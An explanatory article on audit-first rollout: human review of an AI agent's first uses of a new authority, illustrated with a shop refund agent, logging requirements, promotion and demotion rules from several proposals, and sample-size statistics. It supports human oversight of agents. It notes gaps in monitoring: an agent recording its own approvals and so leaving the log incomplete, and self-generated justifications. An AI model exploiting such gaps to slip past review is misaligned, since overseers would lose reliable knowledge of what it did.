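# Human review of an AI agent's first uses of a new authority (audit-first rollout)

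## What audit-first rollout is, and the two alternatives

Audit-first rollout is a way of giving an AI agent a new permission. The organisation that runs the agent logs every early use of the permission, has a person check each one, and reduces the checking only when the results support doing so. Utah's prescription pilots already use this scheme and fix in advance the number of cases a person reviews.

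The practice has no settled name, though much of the literature uses "graduated", "progressive" or "staged" autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "graduated autonomy" for approval requirements that people relax as an agent demonstrates reliability. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, prefer "earned autonomy" and apply it skill by skill, while *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has a stage of "supervised autonomy" followed by one of "governed autonomy". Some of these terms describe a whole agent's level of autonomy, whereas audit-first rollout applies to one permission at a time. The same agent may change delivery addresses on its own while a person still checks each of its refunds.

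### Being able and being allowed

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model that reasons, instructions that set its behaviour, and tools, which are outside functions the model can call. Some tools only fetch data, such as an order record, while others change something, for example by sending an email or starting a refund.

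The model emits a structured request for the refund, and the surrounding software executes it (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*). That software can also hold the request, send it to a person or refuse it.

A model may be capable of composing a sensible refund request, but the organisation decides whether the software has permission to execute it without asking anyone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses separate five-level scales for capability and permission, and describes two agents at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole job from a stated goal, but the company has a person approve consequential repairs because an unsupervised bulk reload can corrupt downstream systems. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment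 and may only advise, since nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

The gap can run the other way too. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the running of online services, point out that a simple controller may hold permission to execute one recovery action while a far more sophisticated diagnostic system may only read. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 only advised, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change anything. (The count covers what published evaluations exercised, so systems in private use may well hold more.)

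### What makes an authority new

An authority is permission for an agent to take one kind of action, on stated targets and within stated limits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that may charge a user's stored card for a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, up to $1,500. When the agent proposes a charge of $847, software can check the amount, the destination and the card before any money moves. Software could not make these checks if the permission said only "may handle payments", because it would not specify an amount, a destination or a card.

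The description should also include whether an action can be reversed, because that determines which kinds of review make sense. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where a person can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. Many business actions fall between these two. For example, a shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund but may not get the money back.

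In an invented example, a shop's customer-service agent used to draft refunds, and an employee read each draft and sent the money. The shop now lets the agent issue refunds of up to $100 itself, but only to the original card and only for orders belonging to the customer in the conversation. The agent handles 100 refunds each working day. A review costs $2 in staff time, so reviewing every refund costs $200 a day. A wrong refund costs $60, as much as 30 reviews.

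The model may be identical to last week's and may write the same words. The authority is new all the same, because a mistaken draft used to cost an employee a minute and a mistaken refund now costs money. By the same reasoning the shop would create another new authority if it

- gave the agent a new tool, such as one that issues store credit;
- added a class of case, such as damaged goods where the agent had only handled late parcels;
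- raised the limit from $100 to $500.

In each case, the agent's existing record is weak evidence of how well it will use the new authority. A manager who knows that the agent has handled late parcels well still has little evidence about whether it can judge a photograph of a cracked vase.

Other changes, such as a new model version, a rewritten refund policy or an altered tool interface, are harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues would withdraw an agent's promotion when the evidence, the interface or the range of operation "changes materially", so somebody has to decide which changes are material. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists as an open research question which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting. At $200 a day the shop can afford to treat doubtful changes as new, but the choice is harder for an organisation whose reviewers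 are doctors.

### The stages in order

A full rollout passes through shadow running, pre-release review, after-the-fact review and sampling. Few organisations need all four, but all need a review period. During this period, a person reviews every one of the agent's first uses of the new authority, either before or after the action takes effect.

In shadow running, the agent works on real cases and the system logs its decisions, but a person decides each case as before and nobody acts on the agent's decisions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls this the most important discipline when introducing an agent, because it exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. The agent's wrong decisions don't affect customers at this stage, but it still reads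 real customer data, so a privacy fault is possible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends shadow running partly to find privacy leaks before the agent can act.

With shadow running, the shop also would not learn how customers respond to the agent's decisions, for instance whether they discover that a certain phrase reliably produces a refund. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as passive because the old system is still the one acting.

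The stage is optional, and the shop could skip most of it because it already has months of drafts that employees accepted or corrected. Those drafts are slightly weaker evidence than a shadow run, since the employees saw the agent's answer before forming their own.

Under pre-release review, the agent proposes a refund and the case waits until a person approves or refuses it. The reviewer can still miss errors, and customers with good claims wait longer. Pre-release review is the only sensible starting point for actions that nobody can undo. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint that appears after the payment or message has gone out comes too late to count as consent.

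After-the-fact review lets the refund go out at once, and a person later checks every one. The customer no longer waits, but the shop still pays $200 a day for the checking. Every wrong refund now reaches a customer, and the reviewer can only find it, try to recover the money and stop the next one. If a fault affects every case and the reviewers are a day behind, about a hundred bad refunds go out before anyone sees the first. Zheng and colleagues accept action without prior approval at their supervised level only where someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. An organisation whose agent's actions meet neither condition should skip this stage.

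Sampling means that a person checks only a randomly chosen share of cases. If the shop checks ten of each day's hundred refunds, the cost falls to $20, but an error among the other ninety stays hidden unless something else reveals it, and customers seldom report being refunded too much. Random choice matters because a team that checks only the largest or strangest refunds may catch more errors per hour but cannot work out from them how often the agent is wrong overall. An organisation can also skip sampling, either by keeping full review for longer or by moving straight to automated monitoring and no longer measuring the error rate.

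Moving an authority to lighter review is called promotion, and moving it back is called demotion. Audit-first rollout differs from a canary deployment, an older software practice that sends only a small fraction of real cases to the new system. A canary limits how many cases the agent handles but does not by itself require a person to review any of them. The two work well together. For example, the shop could send the agent ten refunds a day and review all ten.

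### What the log has to hold

The reviewer judges each case from its log entry and has to guess if information is missing. Each entry needs six items.

| Item | In the refund case | What the reviewer cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and its time | Tell whether the agent answered the right question |
| Information the agent saw | Order record, earlier messages, refund policy | Separate bad judgement from bad data |
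| Proposed action | Amount, order number, card | Check the exact thing the software would execute |
| Permission used | The refund authority, its $100 cap and its version | Tell a poor decision from a forbidden one |
| Verdict | Approve, refuse or cannot tell, with name and time | Show later who checked the case, and when |
| Outcome | Whether the money arrived, and only once | Learn whether an approved refund was right |

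The first five items mostly require saving what the system already has. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes adding the agent's chain of reasoning, linked to the request that triggered it, so that the entry covers why the agent acted as well as what it did. That helps a reviewer, but Shi and DiFranzo caution that the system that took the action may also have generated the explanation used to justify it. A reviewer does better to read the order record before the agent's reasons.

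Checking outcomes takes more work because a payment system's "success" message confirms only that it accepted an instruction. Zhao and colleagues likewise object to treating a tool's successful response as proof that a failed service has recovered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for showing the intended and observed changes side by side. In the shop, that means comparing the approved refund with the card statement.

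Such a comparison also tests whether the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals, and recommends testing coverage against a record the agent does not write. If the payment company's statement shows 103 refunds and the log holds 100, three went out without review. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but automatic recording can still miss some.

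Developers seem to document the early part of this record much more often than the later part. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and governance documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, six the placement of checkpoints, four the independence of whoever validates the result, and two recovery from a wrong action. They chose the documents by hand and could see only what was public, so the figures do not measure what companies have built.

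The agreement rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer would have done what the agent proposed. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate, which is the share of the agent's real errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose four of the shop's hundred refunds are wrong, and the reviewer notices two of them and objects to nothing else. The agreement rate is then 98%, although the agent was right in only 96% of cases, and the detection rate is 50%. The reviewer's verdicts are enough to calculate the agreement rate but not the detection rate, because a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct refund. As Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

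### Standing pre-approval and post-hoc monitoring

An organisation has two simpler alternatives to a staged rollout. Under standing pre-approval, a person must approve every use, with no planned end. Under post-hoc monitoring, the agent acts alone from the first use, and people or software check the logs for problems afterwards.

Standing pre-approval is, in theory, the more cautious of the two. A person reviews every refund for as long as the agent runs, so review is still in place if the mix of cases changes. The usual objection is that reviewers stop paying attention. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, predicts that overloaded teams will approve mechanically or bypass the approval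 step. Both claims are plausible, but they are designers' assertions without measurements to support them. The cost is easier to establish, since the shop pays $200 a day for as long as the agent runs, however well it performs. Pre-approval is still the right arrangement for some actions, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* permanently requires human authorisation for certain classes of action.

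Post-hoc monitoring costs little and delays nobody. It also covers the thousandth case as readily as the first, so it can catch a fault too rare to appear during a review period. It is weakest at the start, when nobody knows the error rate and every error takes effect. An alarm may catch twenty refunds to one card, but it will miss a $45 refund for a parcel that arrived on time, because the refund looks normal until someone reads the order record.

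In audit-first rollout, a human gives a verdict on every early case, as in standing pre-approval, but the agent is meant to eventually act without one, as in post-hoc monitoring. The verdicts are the evidence for ending the review. When they aren't used this way, people tend to drift from one arrangement to the other based on how confident they feel. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), an account of a company's own programming tool, reports that developers began by confirming every file edit and command, then switched to autonomous mode at their own pace as their confidence grew. That may have worked well for code that would go through further tests. But confidence can grow because the agent is reliable or because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet, and only a record of checked cases helps to tell these apart.

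The record of early cases is useful only to the extent that later cases resemble them. If a shop reviews its agent's refunds during a quiet May and gives the agent more independence based on that record, it has still learned little about how the agent will handle refunds in the week after Christmas.

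## How written proposals and guidance specify the review

The shop in the refund example has decided to review its agent's first refunds, but it still needs a rule for ending the review, a person authorized to apply that rule, and a rule for restarting the review. Researchers, companies and public bodies published many such schemes in 2025 and 2026. Most call for an agent to earn lighter review, but very few specify how long or how good its record must be. Only two of the proposals below include any test, and neither test involved real reviewers moving a working agent to lighter review.

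### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, give the most precise rule. Their design, the Digital Apprentice, moves each skill through a series of tiers.

A skill starts at an observe-only tier, where the agent takes in conversations between people and forms hypotheses about how the professional works, but produces no output. After a set number of sessions, a person may authorise it to write isolated drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one. At the next tier, the drafts are intended to be carried out, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. At the top tier, the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

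The last promotion takes the agent directly from pre-release review to post-hoc monitoring, with no after-the-fact review or sampling in between. An employee who read all hundred refunds one day would read none the next unless monitoring triggered an alert.

The observing tier carries some risk even though the agent takes no action, because the agent records other people's conversations. Weber and Taneja want the organisation to establish a lawful basis for the recording, and the rights of the people observed, before the recording begins. Their examples are coaching sessions and clinical exchanges.

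A person's authorisation is enough to take a skill out of the observing tier. Every later promotion has to meet all of these conditions:

```
ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ)
ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr
share of outputs in Wₜ with Q(x) ≥ τ  is at least p   (only if a scorer exists)
H_auth = 1
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wₜ | The current window: N outputs in a row for one skill, with no overlap between windows | N left open |
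| ρ(W) | Correction rate: the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct | Measured |
| k | How many windows back the comparison reaches | 3 |
| τ_corr | The highest acceptable correction rate | Left open |
| Q(x), τ, p | An automatic quality score for output x, the lowest acceptable score, and the share of outputs that must reach it | Left open |
| H_auth | 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, otherwise 0 | |

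Suppose the shop treats each day's hundred refunds as a window, accepts at most two corrections per hundred, and has no automatic scorer. Employees correct six refunds on the first day, five on the second, four on the third and two on the fourth. The fourth day is within the limit and better than the first, so the shop may promote the agent if someone signs off. An agent needs at least four windows to qualify, because the formula compares each window with the one three windows earlier. The shop therefore has to review at least 400 refunds, which costs $800. With windows of 20 refunds, the minimum would be 80 refunds, but the formula doesn't specify a window size.

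Because the shop requires the correction rate to fall, it could never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the first day. An agent that steadily needed about one correction per hundred would pass roughly a third of the checks, when the later window happened to have a lower rate than the earlier one. The requirement suits an agent that learns from its corrections. An organisation whose agent is competent from the start would do better to drop the requirement and keep the limit on the correction rate.

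The correction rate also falls when reviewers stop checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the reviewer receives a case with a known answer. They also describe reviewer engagement as something to monitor, but no term in the formula measures it. The shop could add its own condition, such as requiring reviewers to have caught nine of the last ten planted errors before anyone may sign a promotion.

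The system demotes a skill without requiring a signature when the correction rate in a window exceeds a set limit, or when its measure of how unfamiliar the cases are exceeds another. The paper gives no value for either limit. To regain its level, the skill must pass the whole formula again and receive a new authorisation.

This safeguard can fail at the top tier, because nobody checks routine outputs there. If eight of a day's hundred refunds are wrong but employees see only the two that customers complain about, the measured correction rate is 2% and the agent keeps its authority. For the trigger to work, the organisation would have to keep sampling outputs or use an automatic scorer it trusts.

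Weber and Taneja ran a pilot on a different part of the system, which did not test the promotion formula or the demotion rule. One AI model wrote answers to between 40 and 60 prompts per condition, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as grounding and whether the answer gave a clear next step. The average score was 0.717 when the model could only look up source documents, and 0.957 after it had also received a structured account of the professional's methods. The average fell to 0.930 when the questions moved to a new topic, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and the answers were scored before any human check. The pilot is modest evidence that software can detect and repair a drop in quality, as judged by another model.

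### Authority that follows current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) builds its design around records that are accurate but no longer relevant. Evidence counts only if it is both valid, meaning the result still stands, and applicable, meaning current conditions match those under which the result was obtained. The shop's review from a quiet May is still valid after Christmas, since nobody has found a mistake in it, but it may not be applicable once customers are returning presents that somebody else bought.

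The system recalculates the agent's authority whenever something relevant changes in the agent or its environment. It sets aside the evidence that depended on what changed and withdraws any claim that the remaining evidence no longer supports. It then applies the organisation's policy to the remaining claims to determine what the agent may do. The organisation also sets a maximum level of authority in advance, which the agent cannot exceed however good the evidence is.

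Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner evaluated in normal markets. A severe disruption makes that evaluation inapplicable, even though the model, strategy and credentials haven't changed. The system might then cut the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each trade, or allow the agent only to recommend trades. The agent can regain its lost authority through new evidence. The design doesn't use a single sequence of tiers, so authority can shrink in one respect while it grows in another. For example, the shop could lower the agent's refund limit to $50 and, in the same week, let it handle damaged goods.

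Continuous adjustment creates a timing problem that a fixed review period mostly avoids. The agent may get permission for an action, then lose the underlying authority while the action is still waiting in a queue. Shajari numbers each successive state of authority and stamps the number on every approved action. If an action is stamped 41 and the current state is 42, the software at the point of execution blocks it, and the agent must seek permission again under the new limits.

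Shajari tested a prototype on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing and restoring authority, changes that should have had no effect, and rejecting out-of-date orders. They show that the software can follow its policy in one setting, which is all Shajari claims. The organisation has to write the policy and decide how many reviewed cases should justify how much authority. The system also has to learn of a change before it can respond. A shop that doesn't know its customers' behaviour has shifted will go on treating the May evidence as applicable.

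### Stricter requirements for graver actions

A shop might reasonably want more proof before its agent refunds $100 than before it refunds $5. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, express this with what they call a delegation envelope, a region of actions that an institution authorises in advance. An action lies inside the envelope if the agent

- has understood the task;
- relies on admissible evidence;
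- uses a permitted method;
- acts within its institutional authority.

Software usually cannot be certain of all four, so Armesto and Kolb set a required probability. The agent may act alone if

```
Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))
```

where R(a) is the severity of action a, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The shop might demand 90% confidence for a $5 refund and 99% for one of $100. Armesto and Kolb give no values. In their own example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must ask a person about anything international.

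The probability is hard to obtain. A language model can output a confidence of 99%, but the shop has no reason to believe that figure until it has compared such figures with results. A review period could provide the comparison. If reviewers found errors in five of the hundred refunds to which the agent had assigned 99% confidence, the shop would know to discount the figure. Armesto and Kolb present their paper as a conceptual framework and research agenda, and report no deployment.

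They do point out that an institution may let a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both. A review of single cases can miss such sequences of actions. Similarly, five $90 refunds on one order each fall under the shop's $100 limit, and a reviewer who sees them on five separate days may approve them all. The reviewer needs to see the running total as well as the case. The risk grows when several agents work together, and the cyber-security agencies of five English-speaking countries warned in May 2026 of failures that spread from one agent to another.

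Other designs handle severity with fixed categories. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Their hospital discharge agent may compare medication lists by itself and draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may never sign a discharge order or send the instructions to the patient. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners about the scheme and leave validation on real systems for later.

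Arora and colleagues also give one of the few concrete numbers in this literature, though it concerns the decision to build an agent. They say a team should first commit to a measurable advantage, such as a 20% cut in discharge delays over 90 patient episodes. They argue that without such a commitment, nobody could ever show that the decision to use an agent was wrong. The same reasoning applies to ending a review, because a team that picks its acceptable error rate after seeing the results can always find one that the agent has met.

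AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also makes severity the main criterion. It has three tiers: the agent acts alone, acts while an operator is notified, or waits for approval. The tier depends on the action's impact and reversibility, not on the agent's record. In its related guidance on human approval, AWS lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval. A shop that followed this guidance strictly would have a person approve even a $5 refund, no matter how many refunds the agent had already handled correctly.

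AWS describes an exception, the persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a specific pattern of operation once, and later operations that match it go ahead without asking. AWS wants each grant to be tied to a particular command, resource or form of request, and to be open to audit and revocation. Higher-risk operations either cannot have such a grant or need fresh confirmation on a schedule. In effect, the reviewer checks only one use. That may be enough for an operation that is identical each time, such as restarting a particular server, but it is far too few for refunds, where the form of the request stays the same and the decision depends on the customer's story.

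AWS also recommends an automatic filter that removes policy violations before a human reviewer sees them. This saves reviewers' time, but the agreement rate then measures the agent and the filter together. If the shop later removes the filter to save money, the earlier agreement rate no longer applies to the system it is running.

### What public and industry guidance leaves open

Guidance from public bodies and industry mostly leaves each organisation to turn the principle of earned autonomy into a rule.

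The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, sets out the most detailed procedure. It gives every deployment a written profile that records what the agent may do, which actions need a checkpoint, who owns the risk, and what evidence would justify more authority. These evidence requirements, which the playbook calls promotion gates, can include safety results, accuracy thresholds, comparisons with human performance and time saved. Each organisation sets its own figures according to the risk. The Forum drew on workshops, working-group meetings and interviews, and calls the model an early contribution that will need revision. The playbook reports no comparison between organisations that used the profile and those that did not.

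*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* also bases progress through its stages on demonstrated reliability and leaves the approval thresholds configurable. Its worked example is a hypothetical agent that answers customers' emails.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells organisations to define checkpoints for human approval in four cases: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. It also expects organisations to verify after deployment that the agent still works as intended. Weber and Taneja class the framework among those that remain high-level, and see their own contribution as the mechanism for moving between levels.

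The EU AI Act is binding law, but its requirements are similar. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can intervene, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output. An organisation could satisfy both articles with a review period, standing pre-approval, or monitoring and a working stop button. Neither article specifies how many cases to check or what result would justify checking fewer. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

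| Source | Number of reviewed uses | Standard for lighter review | Who decides | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | At least four windows of unstated length | Falling correction rate, below an unstated limit | A human, not further specified | Answer quality, scored by an AI model |
| Shajari | Left to the organisation's policy | Evidence that is valid and applicable now | The organisation, through its policy and ceiling | Simulated trading |
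| Armesto and Kolb | The rule does not count uses | Confidence that rises with severity, no values | The institution that ratifies the rules | None |
| Arora and colleagues | None | None; the type of action fixes the tier | Clinicians sign off model upgrades in the hospital example | None |
| World Economic Forum | None | Promotion gates that each organisation sets | A named risk owner | None |
| AWS | One, for a persistent trust grant | Impact and reversibility | The reviewer, for a persistent trust grant | None |
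| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | None | None | Not specified for lighter review | Not applicable |

The state pilots in Utah, by contrast, do fix numbers.

### Who may promote

None of these schemes lets the agent expand its own authority, but they differ on who should decide. The World Economic Forum makes a deployment owner responsible for the agent's results and has a separate accountable risk owner approve the first grant of authority and every expansion. The organisation must also decide in advance what happens if the risk owner and the person running the agent day to day disagree.

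The separation seems worthwhile. In the shop, the customer-service manager saves $200 a day by ending the review, while wrong refunds come out of the finance department's budget. That manager could honestly find the evidence persuasive and sign too early. If the finance manager also has to sign, one of the signers has a reason to consider the cost of wrong refunds.

The objection is that a risk owner may know little about the work. The finance manager can read an error rate but may not be able to tell whether a photograph shows a vase that broke in the post or one that fell off a shelf. To address this, the Forum would have specialists define acceptable performance and interpret the results, while the risk owner still makes the decision.

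The reviewer decides whether to issue AWS's persistent trust grant, often while working through a queue. The reviewer knows the case best but also has the strongest reason to want fewer cases to review. AWS limits the possible damage by keeping each grant narrow, but requiring a second person's approval would be sensible wherever the operation involves money.

### Whether demotion waits for a person

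Weber and Taneja and Shajari both let software reduce an agent's authority immediately. The World Economic Forum relies more on people. An on-call operations owner intervenes when the agent crosses a boundary, and must be able to pause it, revoke its access and reverse its work without delay. The Forum also calls for immediate containment when certain warning signs appear, such as an agent accumulating credentials it doesn't need.

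The costs favour automatic demotion for an agent like the shop's. A false alarm costs $200 for a day of unnecessary review. A fault that makes 10% of refunds wrong costs $600 for every day people spend discussing whether it is real. The balance would differ for an agent that restarts failed hospital systems, because a sudden return to human approval could itself do harm.

If a trigger fires too easily, the agent will keep moving back and forth between tiers and employees will learn to ignore the alarm. Weber and Taneja prevent this by using a rate over a whole window rather than single errors. A shop that adopts automatic demotion should also decide beforehand who would do the reviewing. By the time a demotion comes, the employees who used to check refunds may have other jobs, and a hundred customers a day will be waiting for them. For approvals that nobody answers in time, AWS recommends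 passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

Somebody then has to find out why corrections have risen, and Weber and Taneja distinguish several possible causes. If the manager has started refusing refunds for parcels less than five days late, employees will correct an agent that still follows the old practice, and the remedy is to show it new examples. If the agent has got worse, the organisation should restore the earlier version and review more often. If the scoring standard has changed, someone has to rescore the old results before comparing them with the new ones.

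### When a change restarts the review

A record describes the agent that produced it, but organisations often replace models, rewrite prompts and alter tools. The proposals disagree about how much of the record still applies after such changes.

Shajari takes the strictest position in principle, which is that a changed agent does not keep its authority just because it has the same name and credentials. In practice, the system rechecks only the evidence that depended on the changed part. This works well for a component with clear boundaries, such as the connection to the payment company, but is harder to apply to a prompt. A manager who adds "be warmer with upset customers" intends to change the tone, but the instruction might also make the agent more likely to accept their claims. Anyone who declares in advance that tone and refund decisions are independent is making a guess that needs testing.

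Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, people assess each change against the existing authorisation. A new model or prompt needs re-authorisation if it affects what the agent does in practice, and the organisation records which version produced which evidence. This is flexible, but it depends heavily on the person who decides whether the mandate is affected. The team that wants to install the upgrade should probably not make that judgement.

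Arora and colleagues would retest an agent after every model upgrade. For the hospital agent, the tests cover each boundary between permitted and forbidden actions and each condition for calling a clinician, and the upgrade needs clinical sign-off. For an agent that comments on program code, where mistakes do little harm, they would use a 30-day sample to recheck its limits and the accuracy of its comments. They stress that average accuracy is not enough. An upgraded agent could write better discharge instructions than its predecessor but also be more likely to send them without asking.

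A complete restart can use up all the review time that the promotion saved. If the shop needs 400 reviewed refunds each time and changes its prompt every Monday, it spends four of the week's five working days under full review. With one change a month, that falls to about a fifth of its working days. An organisation that insists on full restarts therefore has a reason to combine its changes into fewer releases or, worse, to stop describing them as changes.

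Regression tests are a cheaper way to check small changes. The shop still has the log entries for 400 refunds that people have checked, including the information the agent saw. It could run the new version on those cases without issuing any refunds and have an employee read only the decisions that differ. If twelve differ, the check costs $24. The test would catch a new prompt that made the agent more generous on familiar cases. It would miss changes in how customers behave towards the new version, because the old messages are fixed, and it would not test kinds of case absent from the log. A short period of live review afterwards would fill some of that gap. A new tool or a higher refund limit creates a new authority, so the full review has to begin again.

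Agents that learn on the job don't fit any of these rules neatly. Weber and Taneja's apprentice stores each correction and uses it to steer later answers within hours, so the agent has changed somewhat between the first window and the fourth. The design is meant to do this, which is why their formula checks for improvement. But the agent keeps changing after its promotion, when far fewer people read what it does. Weber and Taneja would reject an update to the underlying model if quality scores fell, which protects against bad changes that the scorer can detect. The shop could also freeze the agent's stored corrections before the final window of the review, then treat any later batch of corrections as a new version and test it on the logged cases.

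## How many uses to review

Most written proposals leave each organisation to choose how many uses to review. An organisation can calculate this number statistically once it has decided how high an error rate it can accept and how sure it wants to be that the agent's rate is lower. The simplest calculation applies when the agent makes no errors during the review.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an employee reviews n of the agent's refunds and finds no errors. If the agent gets each refund wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that errs on 10% of refunds would get ten in a row right about 35% of the time, so ten clean refunds are weak evidence against that error rate. It would get 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time.

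The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05
ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it.

| Clean reviews (n) | 95% upper limit on the error rate | 3/n |
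|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Utah's pilots use two of these counts, 100 and 250. An organisation needs 299 clean reviews to show that the error rate is under 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is under 0.1%. At a hundred refunds a day, the shop could reach 299 in three working days and 2,995 in six weeks.

After 250 refunds without an error, the agent's true error rate may well be far below the 1.2% limit, and could even be zero. But it could also be about 1.2%, which would mean about 300 wrong refunds in a year of 25,000.

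An organisation can also choose a confidence level other than 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software that has learned by trial and error, uses 90% and needs about 45 clean trials to show a failure rate under 5%. At 95% it would need 59. For the shop's 1% target, the count is 230 at 90% confidence, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers an exact formula to the rule of three because small medical pilots may call for a different confidence level.

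Taneja and Weber, whose Digital Apprentice didn't specify the size of its windows, apply the same formula to agents that run commands on a computer in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). They criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten clean cases can't exclude an error rate as high as 25.9%. They propose requiring more clean runs for actions that can do more harm, with 29 for edits to documentation (where they tolerate a 10% error rate), 59 for ordinary commands (5%) and 149 for changes to business logic (2%). Thirteen classes of action, including software deployments and access to credentials, never qualify for promotion. The formula determines the counts, but the tolerated error rates are a proposal by a company that makes such a control system, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

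### Errors that the reviewer misses

If the reviewer's detection rate is d, each refund produces a recorded error with probability dε, and the limit after a clean record becomes

```
ε = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d
```

If a reviewer catches a fraction d of errors, the limit is 1/d times as high as it would be if the reviewer caught them all. After 250 clean refunds, the limit is 1.2% for a perfect reviewer, 1.7% for one who catches 70% of errors, and 2.4% for one who catches half. To show an error rate under 1%, the shop would need 427 clean reviews at a 70% catch rate and 598 at 50%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise recommends that, before applying the rule of three, medical researchers ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects.

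The shop can estimate d by planting errors, but ten are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose its reviewers have caught nine of the last ten planted errors. A reviewer who catches only 61% of errors would do that well about one time in twenty, so the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is 61%. At that rate, 250 clean refunds would put the upper limit on the agent's error rate at nearly 2%.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar problem with using two separately written programs to check each other. In experiments, the second program helped much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any program, so the two tend to fail together. A photograph of a cracked vase that misleads the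 agent could mislead the employee too. If so, the employee will catch a smaller share of the agent's real mistakes than of the planted ones, and the shop should plant errors that resemble mistakes the agent has made.

### Rules that allow some errors

If an agent must make no errors during review, many good agents will fail. An agent that gets 0.2% of refunds wrong, a fifth of the shop's 1% target, still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 299 refunds. Many organisations would rather allow a few errors and fail the agent only if it reaches a set number.

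Suppose the shop reviews 50 refunds, its reviewer catches 70% of errors, and the agent fails at the third detected error. The agent passes if the reviewer detects zero, one or two, which has the probability

```
P(pass) = (1−q)⁵⁰ + 50·q·(1−q)⁴⁹ + 1225·q²·(1−q)⁴⁸      where q = 0.7ε
```

For an agent that errs on 20% of refunds, q is 0.14. The three terms come to 0.05%, 0.43% and 1.72%, so the agent passes about 2% of the time. For an agent that errs on 1%, q is 0.007 and the terms add up to 99.5%, so it fails about 0.5% of the time.

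| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 97% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 2% |

The rule works well for distinguishing excellent agents from terrible ones, but much less well for agents in between. A team that cannot tolerate a 5% error rate would still promote an agent with that rate three times out of four. An agent that passes with two detected errors could have a true error rate as high as 17%.

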